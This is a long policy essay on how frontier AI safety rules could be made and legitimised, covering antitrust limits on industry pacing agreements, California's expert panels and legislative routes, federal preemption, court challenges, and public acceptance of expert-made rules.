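The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Amodei called for industry-wide pacing on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

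The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to rivals agreeing to do so, which they say makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They will have to prove an agreement, and praising someone's essay on social media is weak evidence of one. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that companies could begin safety work without waiting for an exemption (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

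An agreement among AI companies on the pace of development may be illegal even if its motive is good. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not argue that competition was the danger. The case for pacing AI is uncomfortably similar, since its supporters say that the race makes companies careless.

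Lawyers disagree about how far that reasoning goes. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law protects such agreements. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the laboratories chose their words badly and could have stressed joint safety protocols and described slower releases as a by-product.

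Sharing safety information is much less risky. Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq considers that statement a useful model, though the statement does not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

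Shared standards can also make products less safe. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers with a shared safety standard could similarly agree, openly or tacitly, not to exceed it.

A government mandate avoids most of these difficulties. If a statute makes every developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, each company can comply separately, without its rivals' consent. Companies may also lobby for the statute together, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government. Under an antitrust exemption, the companies would set the pace themselves and could choose one that suits the leaders. Congress would at least need to set an end date for the exemption, open the talks to smaller rivals and have an official approve the result.

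California cannot waive federal antitrust law. A state can shield private conduct from that law only by adopting a clear policy and actively supervising those who carry it out. In 2015, the Supreme Court refused immunity to a North Carolina state dental board that practising dentists controlled and that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. If California handed its AI standards to an industry body and did not supervise it, the body's members could also lack immunity. The 2026 panel's proposal that the state set the standards is therefore safer legally as well as politically.

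### How the expert groups handled competition

The 2025 report mentions competition in one of its eight principles, as something transparency can advance. It also encourages states to harmonise their rules to reduce compliance costs. Its advice on thresholds is careful, but it is based on the purpose of each rule rather than on an estimate of what different companies would pay. In Europe, the AI Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, which gave the code's chairs a clearer instruction on this point than either Californian group received.

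For 2026, neither the governor's release, as printed by Random Lengths News, nor CalMatters' list of the recommendations mentions relief for small firms or the cost of compliance. If the state's baseline standards bind all AI companies, as the release says, a company with $20 million in revenue could have to pay the $5 million in the earlier example, which is 25 percent of its revenue. Legislators should decide which companies the standards cover before they debate what the standards require.

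The panel suggested that the state assign evaluators in order to protect their independence, but this could also help smaller developers. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a rich laboratory could hire most of them on long contracts. A smaller developer that had just crossed the threshold might then wait months for a required test. If the state assigned evaluators, it could divide their time fairly among developers.

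The state could also divide the cost of evaluations in proportion to revenue. If evaluating the $500 million company and the $70 billion company costs $5 million each, the smaller company would pay about $71,000 of the $10 million bill and the larger one about $9.9 million. The larger company would complain, with some reason, that it was subsidising a competitor. Assigning evaluators also sends the same people into rival laboratories, so the rules would have to stop them from carrying secrets from one to another.

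ARI would introduce assigned evaluators gradually. Government examiners would do all the verification at first, because there is no healthy private market for it yet. Developers would later add an accredited evaluator of their own choice, and eventually a second one that the government assigns. The Cato Institute prefers to let companies choose freely, because licensing can keep new auditors out. That concern is fair, but it carries less weight while so few auditors exist and the companies are their only customers.

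CalCompute, a public computing cluster, is the only proposal that tries to widen access to computing power directly. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan it, and Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) calls it a "public option for cloud computing". The cluster still needs funding, and the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for sending legislators a framework.

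The surcharge on auditors' fees that the 2026 panel proposed would probably raise very little. If five developers each paid auditors $5 million a year, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $2.5 million. SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train, and a year's revenue from even a 100 percent surcharge would not pay for one. The money could usefully support university researchers and independent testers, but it would not create a competitor to the leading laboratories. The surcharge would also add a fixed cost that weighs most on companies just above the regulatory threshold. A levy on revenue or computing power would raise more and distribute the cost better.

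### An economist on the panel, or a separate authority

Both Californian groups had access to economists. Hadfield, one of the four advisers in 2026, has a doctorate in economics, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* thanks economists among those who gave early feedback. But neither group was instructed to study how the rules would affect competition. An economist with that instruction could have estimated compliance costs for companies of several sizes, checked how many would be near each threshold, and compared a percentage cap with an absolute one.

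A competition authority would have some advantages over another panel member. It can demand figures that companies would not give a volunteer, it has no part in designing the safety rule, and it can publish its opinion under its own name. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already has a checklist for such reviews, which covers limits on the number of suppliers and on their ability or incentive to compete.

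The competition authority should advise rather than hold a veto. Its officials are trained to treat delay and reduced output as harms, but a safety rule may be meant to delay a dangerous model. Legislators have to decide how much competition to give up for safety, but they should know roughly how much a rule would reduce it. In California, the Attorney General enforces both SB 53 and the state's antitrust law, so legislators could ask him for a short public opinion on Newsom's draft bill before they vote.

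## Getting a commission's text through a legislature

Legislators can rewrite almost anything a commission gives them, so opponents who failed to persuade the experts get a second chance to change the text. How much of it survives depends partly on procedure. A legislator can turn the recommendations into a bill, the commission can draft the bill itself, or the legislature can agree in advance to vote on a package it cannot amend.

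### When a legislator writes the bill

California passed SB 53 this way. Elected politicians stay responsible for the wording, and a sponsor can give up some clauses to win votes for the rest. But the resulting law may keep the experts' prestige while losing much of their advice. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

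Legislators can return later to what they cut. Senator Jerry McNerney's September 2026 announcement of SB 813 said that the law codified independent evaluation, one of the main recommendations of the governor's panel. That overstates what the law does, since it doesn't require any developer to undergo an evaluation.

This route also needs a committed sponsor. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, is leaving for Congress, so other legislators will have to sponsor the 2026 proposals.

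### When the commission writes the bill

In February 2022 the president of Brazil's Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed 18 jurists to draft a law on AI. The lower house had already passed a short bill that consisted mostly of general principles. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of Brazil's highest courts, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur.

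The jurists held public hearings and that December delivered a report of more than 900 pages, which included a complete draft bill. Pacheco introduced the draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023. It sorted AI systems by risk, banned some uses, and gave people the right to contest automated decisions. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would have been liable for damage even if they were not at fault. The bill covers AI in general, so it is a better guide to procedure than to the content of frontier rules.

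A finished draft makes it more likely that definitions, duties and penalties fit together. Outsiders can also compare the jurists' text with later versions to see what politicians changed. The draft is not binding, however. A Senate committee worked on the bill for more than a year and postponed its vote several times in 2024, while the National Confederation of Industry warned that the rules would hold back innovation.

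Opposition senators objected most to classifying social media recommendation systems as high-risk, which they linked to censorship. The committee took those systems off the high-risk list days before the final vote. The Senate's version also replaced the jurists' liability rule with one that relied more on existing consumer and civil law. It kept a duty to pay rights-holders for training data, which technology companies had opposed.

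The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 without recording individual votes. The Chamber of Deputies gave it to a special committee in 2025 but had not voted on it by the end of that year, three years after the jurists finished. If the deputies amend the bill, it must go back to the Senate.

Having the commission write the bill therefore saved little time. Jurists were a sensible choice to draft a statute, but they had no special authority when senators argued about which systems were dangerous. Their commission had also disbanded, so its members could defend the text only as individuals.

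### When legislators may not amend the text

By the late 1980s the United States had closed hardly any major military bases for a decade, although the Pentagon had more than it needed. Members of Congress agreed that some bases should close but defended the ones in their own states and districts. Congress tried an independent commission in 1988, and in 1990 it passed the procedure used in later rounds of closures.

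The defence secretary proposes a list of military bases to close. A commission examines it in public hearings and may change it. The president then accepts the whole list or sends it back once for revision. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the entire list within 45 days, and Congress cannot remove individual bases from it.

An example with five districts shows why this works. Each district has one base, and closing a base costs its own district 10 but saves all five districts 3 each. If all five bases close, each district saves 15 and loses 10, which leaves it 5 better off.

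Now suppose Congress can amend the list, and districts A, B and C agree to strike their three closures. Each avoids a cost of 10 and gives up savings of 9, so each gains 1. The three districts have a majority, so they can pass the change, which leaves the other two districts worse off.

| Bases closed | A, B and C (each) | D and E (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 5 | 5 | 25 |
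| Only D and E | 6 | −4 | 10 |

D could then propose closing B, C and E instead. Every district would save 9, leaving A and D 9 better off than with no closures, and B, C and E each 1 worse off. A, D and E would all prefer this to the amended list, but B, C and E would then vote to restore the full package because they would do better under it. A majority can defeat every version, so the result depends on when the voting stops.

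A single vote on the full package ends the bargaining, because all five districts prefer 5 to nothing. But an unfair package can pass the same way. If the commission proposed closing only D and E, the other three districts would vote for that too, so the fairness of the result depends on the commission that writes the list.

It has been effective. Five rounds closed more than 350 installations of all sizes, and in 2005 the House of Representatives voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the last list. But legislators have to give up their right to amend before they know whose bases are at risk. The Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round after 2005, and Congress kept refusing.

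### Why a package vote suits AI rules less well

Most of the costs of frontier AI rules fall on a few companies, many of them in or near San Francisco. Most legislators' districts would barely be affected, so there is no bargain among districts for a single vote on the whole package to preserve.

The greater danger to AI rules is a series of small cuts that companies request and few voters notice. A package vote would help prevent these cuts, because a legislator who wanted to remove an audit clause would have to reject the whole plan in public. But it would also prevent legislators from correcting mistakes.

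A mistake on a base closure list mostly affects one area. In an AI law, a bad definition of "AI research" would spoil both the quarterly compute reports and any cap based on them. California's hurried 2026 plan, which had no public comment period, would be a particularly risky text to freeze. (No parliament could correct the EU's code of practice either, because none voted on it.)

A better compromise would let legislators amend the text but require a published opinion from the experts on every major change before the final vote. Under this rule, legislators could still have removed the audits from SB 53, but only against written advice. The experts would need to stay available for several months after their report, which neither of Newsom's mandates provided for.

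### How Britain settled the 14-day limit

British legislators faced a dispute over values that technical evidence could not settle. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, scientists could study human embryos in the laboratory, and people disagreed deeply about whether they should. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and a developmental biologist.

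The committee's report of July 1984 recommended allowing embryo research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about that time, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee admitted that there was no single biologically correct stopping point, but argued that the public needed a precise limit. An inspector can also check a limit set in days.

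The report printed its members' dissents. Three members opposed all research on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. Thus 13 of the 16 members supported some research, but only nine supported creating embryos for it. Publishing the dissents made the members look less united, but it showed Parliament accurately which recommendation was more contested.

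Parliament took more than six years to act. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for the principle of Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, so researchers were working under the 14-day limit well before it became law.

The government's bill gave members two alternative clauses on embryo research, one banning it and one permitting it under licence. The parties let their members vote as they wished, and in April 1990 the Commons voted to permit research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November and created a permanent authority to issue licences.

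The delay gave scientists and patients time to persuade a sceptical Parliament. Embryo research was slow and small enough for voluntary licensing to work in the meantime. That would be harder with frontier AI, where competitors have much more money at stake.

The two clauses are easier to copy. Members decided the moral question without redrafting the technical parts of the bill. California's legislators could settle the cap on automated AI research the same way, by choosing between two complete clauses, one that imposes a cap at once and one that gives the state power to impose it later.

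### California's calendar and Becerra's pledge

All unfinished bills from the last session expired on 30 November, as Micheli explained to KALW, so legislators must start again with bills introduced on or after 7 December. The state constitution bars committees from hearing an ordinary bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the house waives this rule. A bill introduced on 7 December could therefore have its first hearing on 7 January, three days after Becerra takes office.

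Committee review then takes months. In 2025, the most recent odd-numbered year, fiscal committees had until 23 May to send bills introduced in their own house to the floor, according to the California State Senate's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024). The other house must then repeat the process.

Newsom says four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the report. He did not name them, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions proposals by McNerney on safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and by Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development. Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and accept independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

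If the report is divided among several bills instead of put to a package vote, a popular shutdown power could pass even if the compute cap failed. But opponents could also concentrate on the bill with the fewest defenders, which would probably be the cap.

Becerra's pledge to put the main proposals into law supports the same conclusion, because it left out the cap. The omission does not show that he rejects the cap, since he also called the report "a starting point that I will build on". The pledge also left out money for CalCompute, although he had supported funding it during his campaign, as CalMatters reported.

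The report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom: Call a Special Session on AI Safety* quotes that sentence and disagrees with it. The campaign wants legislators to impose a cap now because it may be too late once the danger is clear.

### Three ways to pass the law, and when each takes effect

In California, a bill ordinarily needs votes from a majority of each house's full membership, so an absent legislator has the same effect as one who votes no. This requirement is in the constitutional text reprinted in the California Legislature's *SCA 6* (2011).

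| Procedure | Votes needed | When the law takes effect | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 21 of 40 senators and 41 of 80 Assembly members | 1 January 2028, if enacted in 2027 | Opponents can seek a referendum |
| Urgency bill | 27 senators and 54 Assembly members | On enactment | May not create an office or change an office's duties |
| Special session | 21 senators and 41 Assembly members | The 91st day after the session adjourns | Only subjects the governor names |

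These dates follow from Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600*, under which an ordinary law takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day waiting period. Even a bill that Becerra signed in February 2027 would not normally take effect until 2028.

Wolffe reported that a special session would let the new laws take effect immediately. That is true only if the bill has an urgency clause, which requires two-thirds support, as the California Budget & Policy Center's *Understanding Special Sessions in California* explains. Without the clause, a law passed in a special session that adjourned on 31 March 2027 would take effect on 30 June.

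This timetable has a recent precedent. Newsom called a special session on oil companies' profits that opened on 5 December 2022. Legislators passed the resulting law in late March 2023, and it took effect on 26 June, more than six months after the session opened.

**Urgency bills.** Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, according to Wiblin, so they could pass an urgency bill without Republican votes. But a small group of reluctant Democrats could demand weaker rules in return for their support. The bill must also state why it is immediately necessary for public peace, health or safety, and each house votes on that statement separately from the bill (Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*). The statement should be easy to write after the summer's attacks.

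The ban on creating offices or changing their duties is a bigger obstacle. Capitol Weekly's *Urgency clause bills in the California Legislature* notes that the ban also covers special privileges. Opponents could argue that a power to order shutdowns changes an existing office's duties, or that a licence to audit is a special privilege. Legislators could reduce this risk by putting companies' duties, such as 48-hour incident reports, in an urgency bill and the state's new powers in a separate ordinary bill.

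In a special session, legislators may pass laws only on the subjects named in the governor's proclamation (California State Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California* (2017)). If Becerra called one on standards, verification, incident reports and shutdowns, legislators who wanted the cap might be unable to add it, so the proclamation's wording could matter as much as any later amendment.

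The nonprofit AVERI has urged Newsom to call a session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra is more likely to make that decision because Newsom has little of his term left. Micheli expects legislative leaders to accommodate the new governor if he wants quick action.

A special session seems the best choice for the shutdown and licensing powers. It needs no two-thirds majority, avoids the restrictions on urgency bills, and could still put a law in force by summer. Its main weakness is that it depends on Becerra and on legislators agreeing to adjourn it promptly.

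**Referendums.** Opponents of a law without an urgency clause have 90 days after enactment to file a petition for a statewide vote on it, under the rule reprinted in the California Legislature's *ACA 4* (2008). The petition needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If it qualifies, the law is suspended until the vote, which would normally be in November 2028 for a law passed in 2027.

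Plastic-bag manufacturers used this power against a ban that California enacted in 2014. They lost the vote in November 2016 but delayed the statewide ban for more than a year. AI companies could easily afford to gather the signatures, but they might not want a public campaign against safety rules, given how voters answered the 2026 exit polls.

Newsom's planned executive order could shorten the wait by letting agencies begin hiring and drafting standards. It cannot create the new duties for companies, and Becerra could withdraw it after taking office. It would mainly help agencies be ready to enforce a law when it takes effect.

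### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone, so the Trump administration has tried other methods. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override existing and future state AI laws.

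Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on them. Wiblin has heard that Congress won't pass an override before the new Congress meets, and that supporters would struggle to find the votes afterwards. Although he campaigns for California's plan, his forecast is plausible because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

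The more likely threat is a federal bill strong enough to win over some supporters of state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

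California might reasonably accept the exchange if the federal power were real, since it would reach developers in every state. The exchange would be bad if Congress overrode SB 53 and gave the new power to an agency that had no staff or didn't want to use it. Congress could avoid that by keeping state laws in force until the federal standards took effect.

State drafters can reduce the risk of conflict too. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's. The new bills could extend this approach to audits and safety standards.

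### Court challenges

Companies can sue and ask a federal judge to block a law before it takes effect. Even if California eventually won such a case, the case could delay the law by a year or more.

Broad political support does little to protect a law in court. California's Senate passed a law on children's online safety by 33 votes to 0 in 2022. A federal judge blocked it in September 2023, months before its main duties were due to begin. In August 2024 an appeals court kept the block on a requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful material. The court saw this as forcing companies to express opinions, even though the assessments would have gone to the state rather than the public.

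So the 2026 plan's requirement for company risk assessments may not survive a court challenge, even if the assessments are kept confidential. Drafters would be safer asking companies only for facts and leaving judgements about danger to the licensed evaluators. California should also have a stronger defence if its AI safety law concentrates on what models do, since the children's safety law concerned what users might see online.

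The bills should also state that if a court strikes down one duty, the others remain in force, and each duty should make sense on its own. Otherwise a successful challenge to the compute reporting duty could delay the shutdown power too. Companies may bring a separate court challenge to the shutdown power the first time an official uses it, so the state should decide beforehand what evidence it would show a judge that day.

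## What makes the result acceptable to the public

Companies accept a safety rule by complying with it or, in Europe, by signing the code, and legislators accept it by voting for it. Most people do none of these things, and few will ever read the rule, so a government can easily claim that the public accepts it without checking.

Acceptance also differs from support. People support a rule when they like what it does, but they accept it when they think the government was entitled to adopt it, even if they wanted something else. Polls on AI mostly measure support, but the difference would matter in California if officials ever shut down a model that millions of people use for work, because many users would dislike the decision.

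### Designing a policy and deciding on it

The best evidence on how people view expert rule-making comes from research on subjects other than AI. Eri Bertsou's *Bring in the Experts?* reports a 2017 survey experiment with 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece, Poland and Romania. Each participant saw two ways of making policy on a single issue, such as climate change or immigration, and chose one. Bertsou randomly varied who would design the policy, make the final decision and carry it out. Each task could go to elected national politicians, a committee of independent experts or EU bodies, and the final decision could also go to a referendum.

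Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. Experts had a similar advantage in carrying out the policy. At the decision stage, it made no significant difference whether experts or parliament had the final say, but a referendum added about 5 points.

People preferred to have experts design policy, but they neither favored nor opposed having experts decide it. Bertsou had expected them to oppose it. Poland was the only country where participants clearly preferred that parliament decide, by 8 points.

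The results also depended on the issue. On climate change, experts gained 18 points as designers and 7.5 as decision-makers. On security and counter-terrorism, they gained 10 points as designers and had no significant gain as decision-makers. Frontier AI is probably closer to security, because researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, while climate scientists broadly agree on the main facts. This is a guess, since Bertsou did not ask about AI.

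Involving experts increased acceptance mainly among people with low or medium trust in politics. A governor who chooses the panel himself and presents its report as his own achievement may lose some of that benefit. Bertsou's participants judged an unnamed committee described as independent. People who learned that one adviser used to work with OpenAI, or that a co-lead owned an AI company, might doubt that the panel is independent.

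People may also want experts to decide because they expect to like the decision. Beiser-McGrath and co-authors (2021) tested this idea in *Parliament, people or technocrats?* with survey experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They argued that people compare the policy they want with current policy, what experts favour and what the rest of society wants.

Voters should prefer whichever decision-maker they expect to set rules closest to the ones they want. Suppose a voter wants AI rules with a strictness of 8 out of 10, and thinks current law is at 3, other citizens at 5 and experts at 7. That voter should want experts to decide, while one who wants a strictness of 2 should prefer to leave the matter to parliament. The experiments supported this argument, which implies that a panel's popularity depends partly on its recommendations. A panel that advised Americans to wait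 and see could lose the support of the people who had most wanted experts involved.

Vittori and co-authors (2023) found that proposals won more support when they came from a technocratic minister, meaning one chosen for expertise rather than a party career. The effect was especially strong among people whose ideology would normally lead them to reject the policy. This comes closer to measuring acceptance than most polls do. But a minister holds office and answers to a government, so the result may not carry over to a panel of four temporary advisers.

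The two findings are compatible, because people may choose decision-makers who agree with them and still take an unwelcome proposal more seriously from an expert than from a politician.

### What Americans say about AI rules

Pollsters have asked more about who should test AI than about who should write the rules. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a 2025 national survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological leadership. In the survey, 72 percent of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48 percent said the government should, and 37 percent said each company should. The figures total 157 percent, so participants could evidently choose more than one answer.

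When asked who should write the rules, 54 percent chose the government, 53 percent chose companies working together, and only 16 percent would let each company write its own. These results support using outside auditors, as in California's 2026 plan, better than having experts write the rules, and suggest the public would accept some role for industry.

Californians hold similar views. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in the state and found that majorities put safety before innovation. Respondents thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. They also wanted industry to help write the guidelines. SB 53, which Newsom had signed the month before, requires the plan but largely lets each company decide what testing to promise in it. Carnegie has a stake in the subject because its then-president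 co-led the working group behind that law.

Support was even higher in June 2026. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults in which 89 percent backed independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Eighty percent would let the federal government block a risky system. When the pollsters asked about rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9 percent thought they were mainly for the public's.

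Some of this support is shallow. The answers on independent review add up to 100 percent with no "not sure" responses, so participants apparently had to take a side. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

A RAND survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025, had a similar result (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or higher. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer. More than half of those who chose an institution picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business.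 The survey did not offer independent experts as an option.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) did include scientific bodies as options in its poll. Asked who should determine the development of very advanced AI, Americans ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest, with AI companies fourth. The institute campaigns for strict rules, so its poll should be treated with some caution, but the order is broadly consistent with Gallup's.

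Some people may trust experts less than others do. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. An audit rule that both parties like could become more divisive if its sponsors present it mainly as the scientists' choice.

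None of these surveys varied who wrote a rule, so they cannot show whether an expert commission makes the same rule more acceptable. An experiment could test this by showing every participant the same audit clause and randomly attributing it to legislators, companies, a state agency or a panel of experts. It could also separate the effect of expertise from that of independence. *Why do people like technocrats?* (Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik, 2025) did this for Austrian ministers by varying their expertise and party ties. For AI, researchers would vary whether the experts had worked for the industry. They should first ask participants what rule they want, so that the experiment can measure how attribution affects people who dislike the clause.

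### The democratic objection and the replies

A popular commission can still be undemocratic. In a democracy every adult should have an equal say in the rules, but a commission gives a few people a much larger say. California's 2025 report drew on consultations with more than 60 experts, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Everyone else in the state could only comment on a finished draft.

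A legislative vote only partly corrects this, because by then the experts have decided which options look serious. This may have happened with liability in 2025.

Critics also object that experts present value choices as facts. The political scientist Robert Dahl made this argument about nuclear weapons in the 1980s. He accepted that specialists know more about the weapons, but denied that this makes them better judges of which risks a country should run. The philosopher David Estlund added that knowing the right answer does not give someone the authority to impose it. In AI policy, SB 53's 50-death threshold and the percentage in a compute cap are value choices.

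The philosophers Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander reply that democracies cannot avoid depending on experts. Without a public commission, legislators would rely more on companies' experts, which would do little to give people a more equal voice. Holst and Molander therefore ask how institutions can keep experts honest. Their answers include rules of conduct, review by other specialists and the public, and panels that combine different disciplines and outlooks.

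The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. These tasks are hard to separate in AI rules, since even setting the pass mark for a safety test involves a value choice.

In practice, the replies to public objections are published reasons, open dissent and review by an elected body. Published reasons help outsiders find a commission's value choices, as the notes on the EU code's drafts did, though few people will read them. Printed dissents, like those in the Warnock committee's report, show those choices more clearly.

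Review by elected legislators is the strongest of these safeguards because they can reject the experts' values as well as their methods. But a government should not assume that a legislative vote will win over the public, since participants in Bertsou's study were about as willing to let experts decide as to let parliament decide. That finding does not answer the democratic objection to rule by experts, because a majority can be content with an arrangement that ignores a minority.

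Giving experts lasting power may be riskier than asking them for advice. A working paper by Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw*, links the transfer of power to central banks, fiscal committees and international courts with the rise of populist parties in almost all advanced democracies. The two trends coincided, but this does not prove one caused the other. The warning applies more to a permanent agency that can cap AI research than to a panel that disbands after two months.

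### What Engaged California added

Public comment is the usual way to involve non-experts. EIN Presswire's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, which carries Newsom's 2025 release, credits the working group with "robust public participation" and says the final report incorporated feedback on the draft. But comment rounds favour organised groups, and counting the comments can mislead officials.

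A Southern California air-quality board received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to charge fees on new gas appliances. The comments came through an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). At least three people told the board they had not sent the comments under their names. The platform denied using AI in this campaign. The board rejected the plan, and insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote.

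California has also tried asking residents directly. Engaged California, a state programme modelled partly on Taiwan's online consultations, began after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. An opinion article in the Miami Herald reports that more than 900 participants made over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 options for the recovery. It says their plan is shaping decisions on burying power lines and issuing building permits, but offers little evidence that officials would have decided differently without it. In a second pilot, more than 1,450 state employees submitted over 2,500 ideas for making government more efficient, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026).

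The first statewide round was mainly about AI at work. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), residents could answer a questionnaire from 7 May to 2 July. Small groups then discussed the ideas online with a facilitator. The organisers chose the group members by lottery from participants who had said they were interested, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*.

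Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that just over 2,700 people took part, fewer than one Californian in 10,000. The number matters less than how they joined. A poll of 1,600 can represent the state if the pollsters sample it well, but people who sign up for a government website about AI probably differ from those who don't. A lottery among volunteers keeps much of that bias unless the organisers correct for it. The governor's office had promised discussion groups that reflected the state's workforce, which would partly correct for it.

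Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the most support in the findings released on 13 October. Participants wanted companies held accountable for the harm they cause, protection from AI's demand for resources, and rules on where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box".

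There is no good evidence that these findings changed the wording of any rule. According to the announcement, they would help guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53 and SB 813, but Newsom had already signed both laws. He had set the expert panel's questions on 18 September, almost a month before the findings appeared. The panel still had five weeks to use the findings, but CalMatters' list of the panel's recommendations includes no rule on liability and nothing on data centres' use of resources. The panel recommended outside checks, which participants would probably welcome, but Newsom had already asked for those in his order.

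This was partly a missed opportunity, because the Government Operations Agency helped run the public programme and also prepared the experts' report. It could have asked residents about catastrophic risk and given their answers to the panel.

Using AI to process people's answers is another concern. Micah Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a partner in the programme, warns that although AI helps officials absorb huge amounts of public input, it can also obscure what is authentically human in it. Publishing the original comments beside the summary, with names removed, would let outsiders check the summary against them.

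A bill introduced in 2026, AB 2103, would address the lack of follow-up. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state would have to report every year on who took part in each round, what they recommended and what happened to the previous year's recommendations. Outside funders could not help choose the topics.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected residents, balanced to resemble the population, hear evidence and agree on recommendations. Random selection makes an assembly much harder to flood than a comment round, and members have time to learn about the subject.

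In early 2024, while Belgium held the EU's rotating presidency, it brought together 60 residents over three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. Negotiators had already reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not influence the Act's main choices.

Taiwan timed its consultation better. In March 2024 about 450 randomly selected people discussed online how to deal with AI-generated fraud and false information. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made large platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister during the consultation, has presented the law as a result of it. The timing makes this plausible, although the government had its own reasons to act against fraud.

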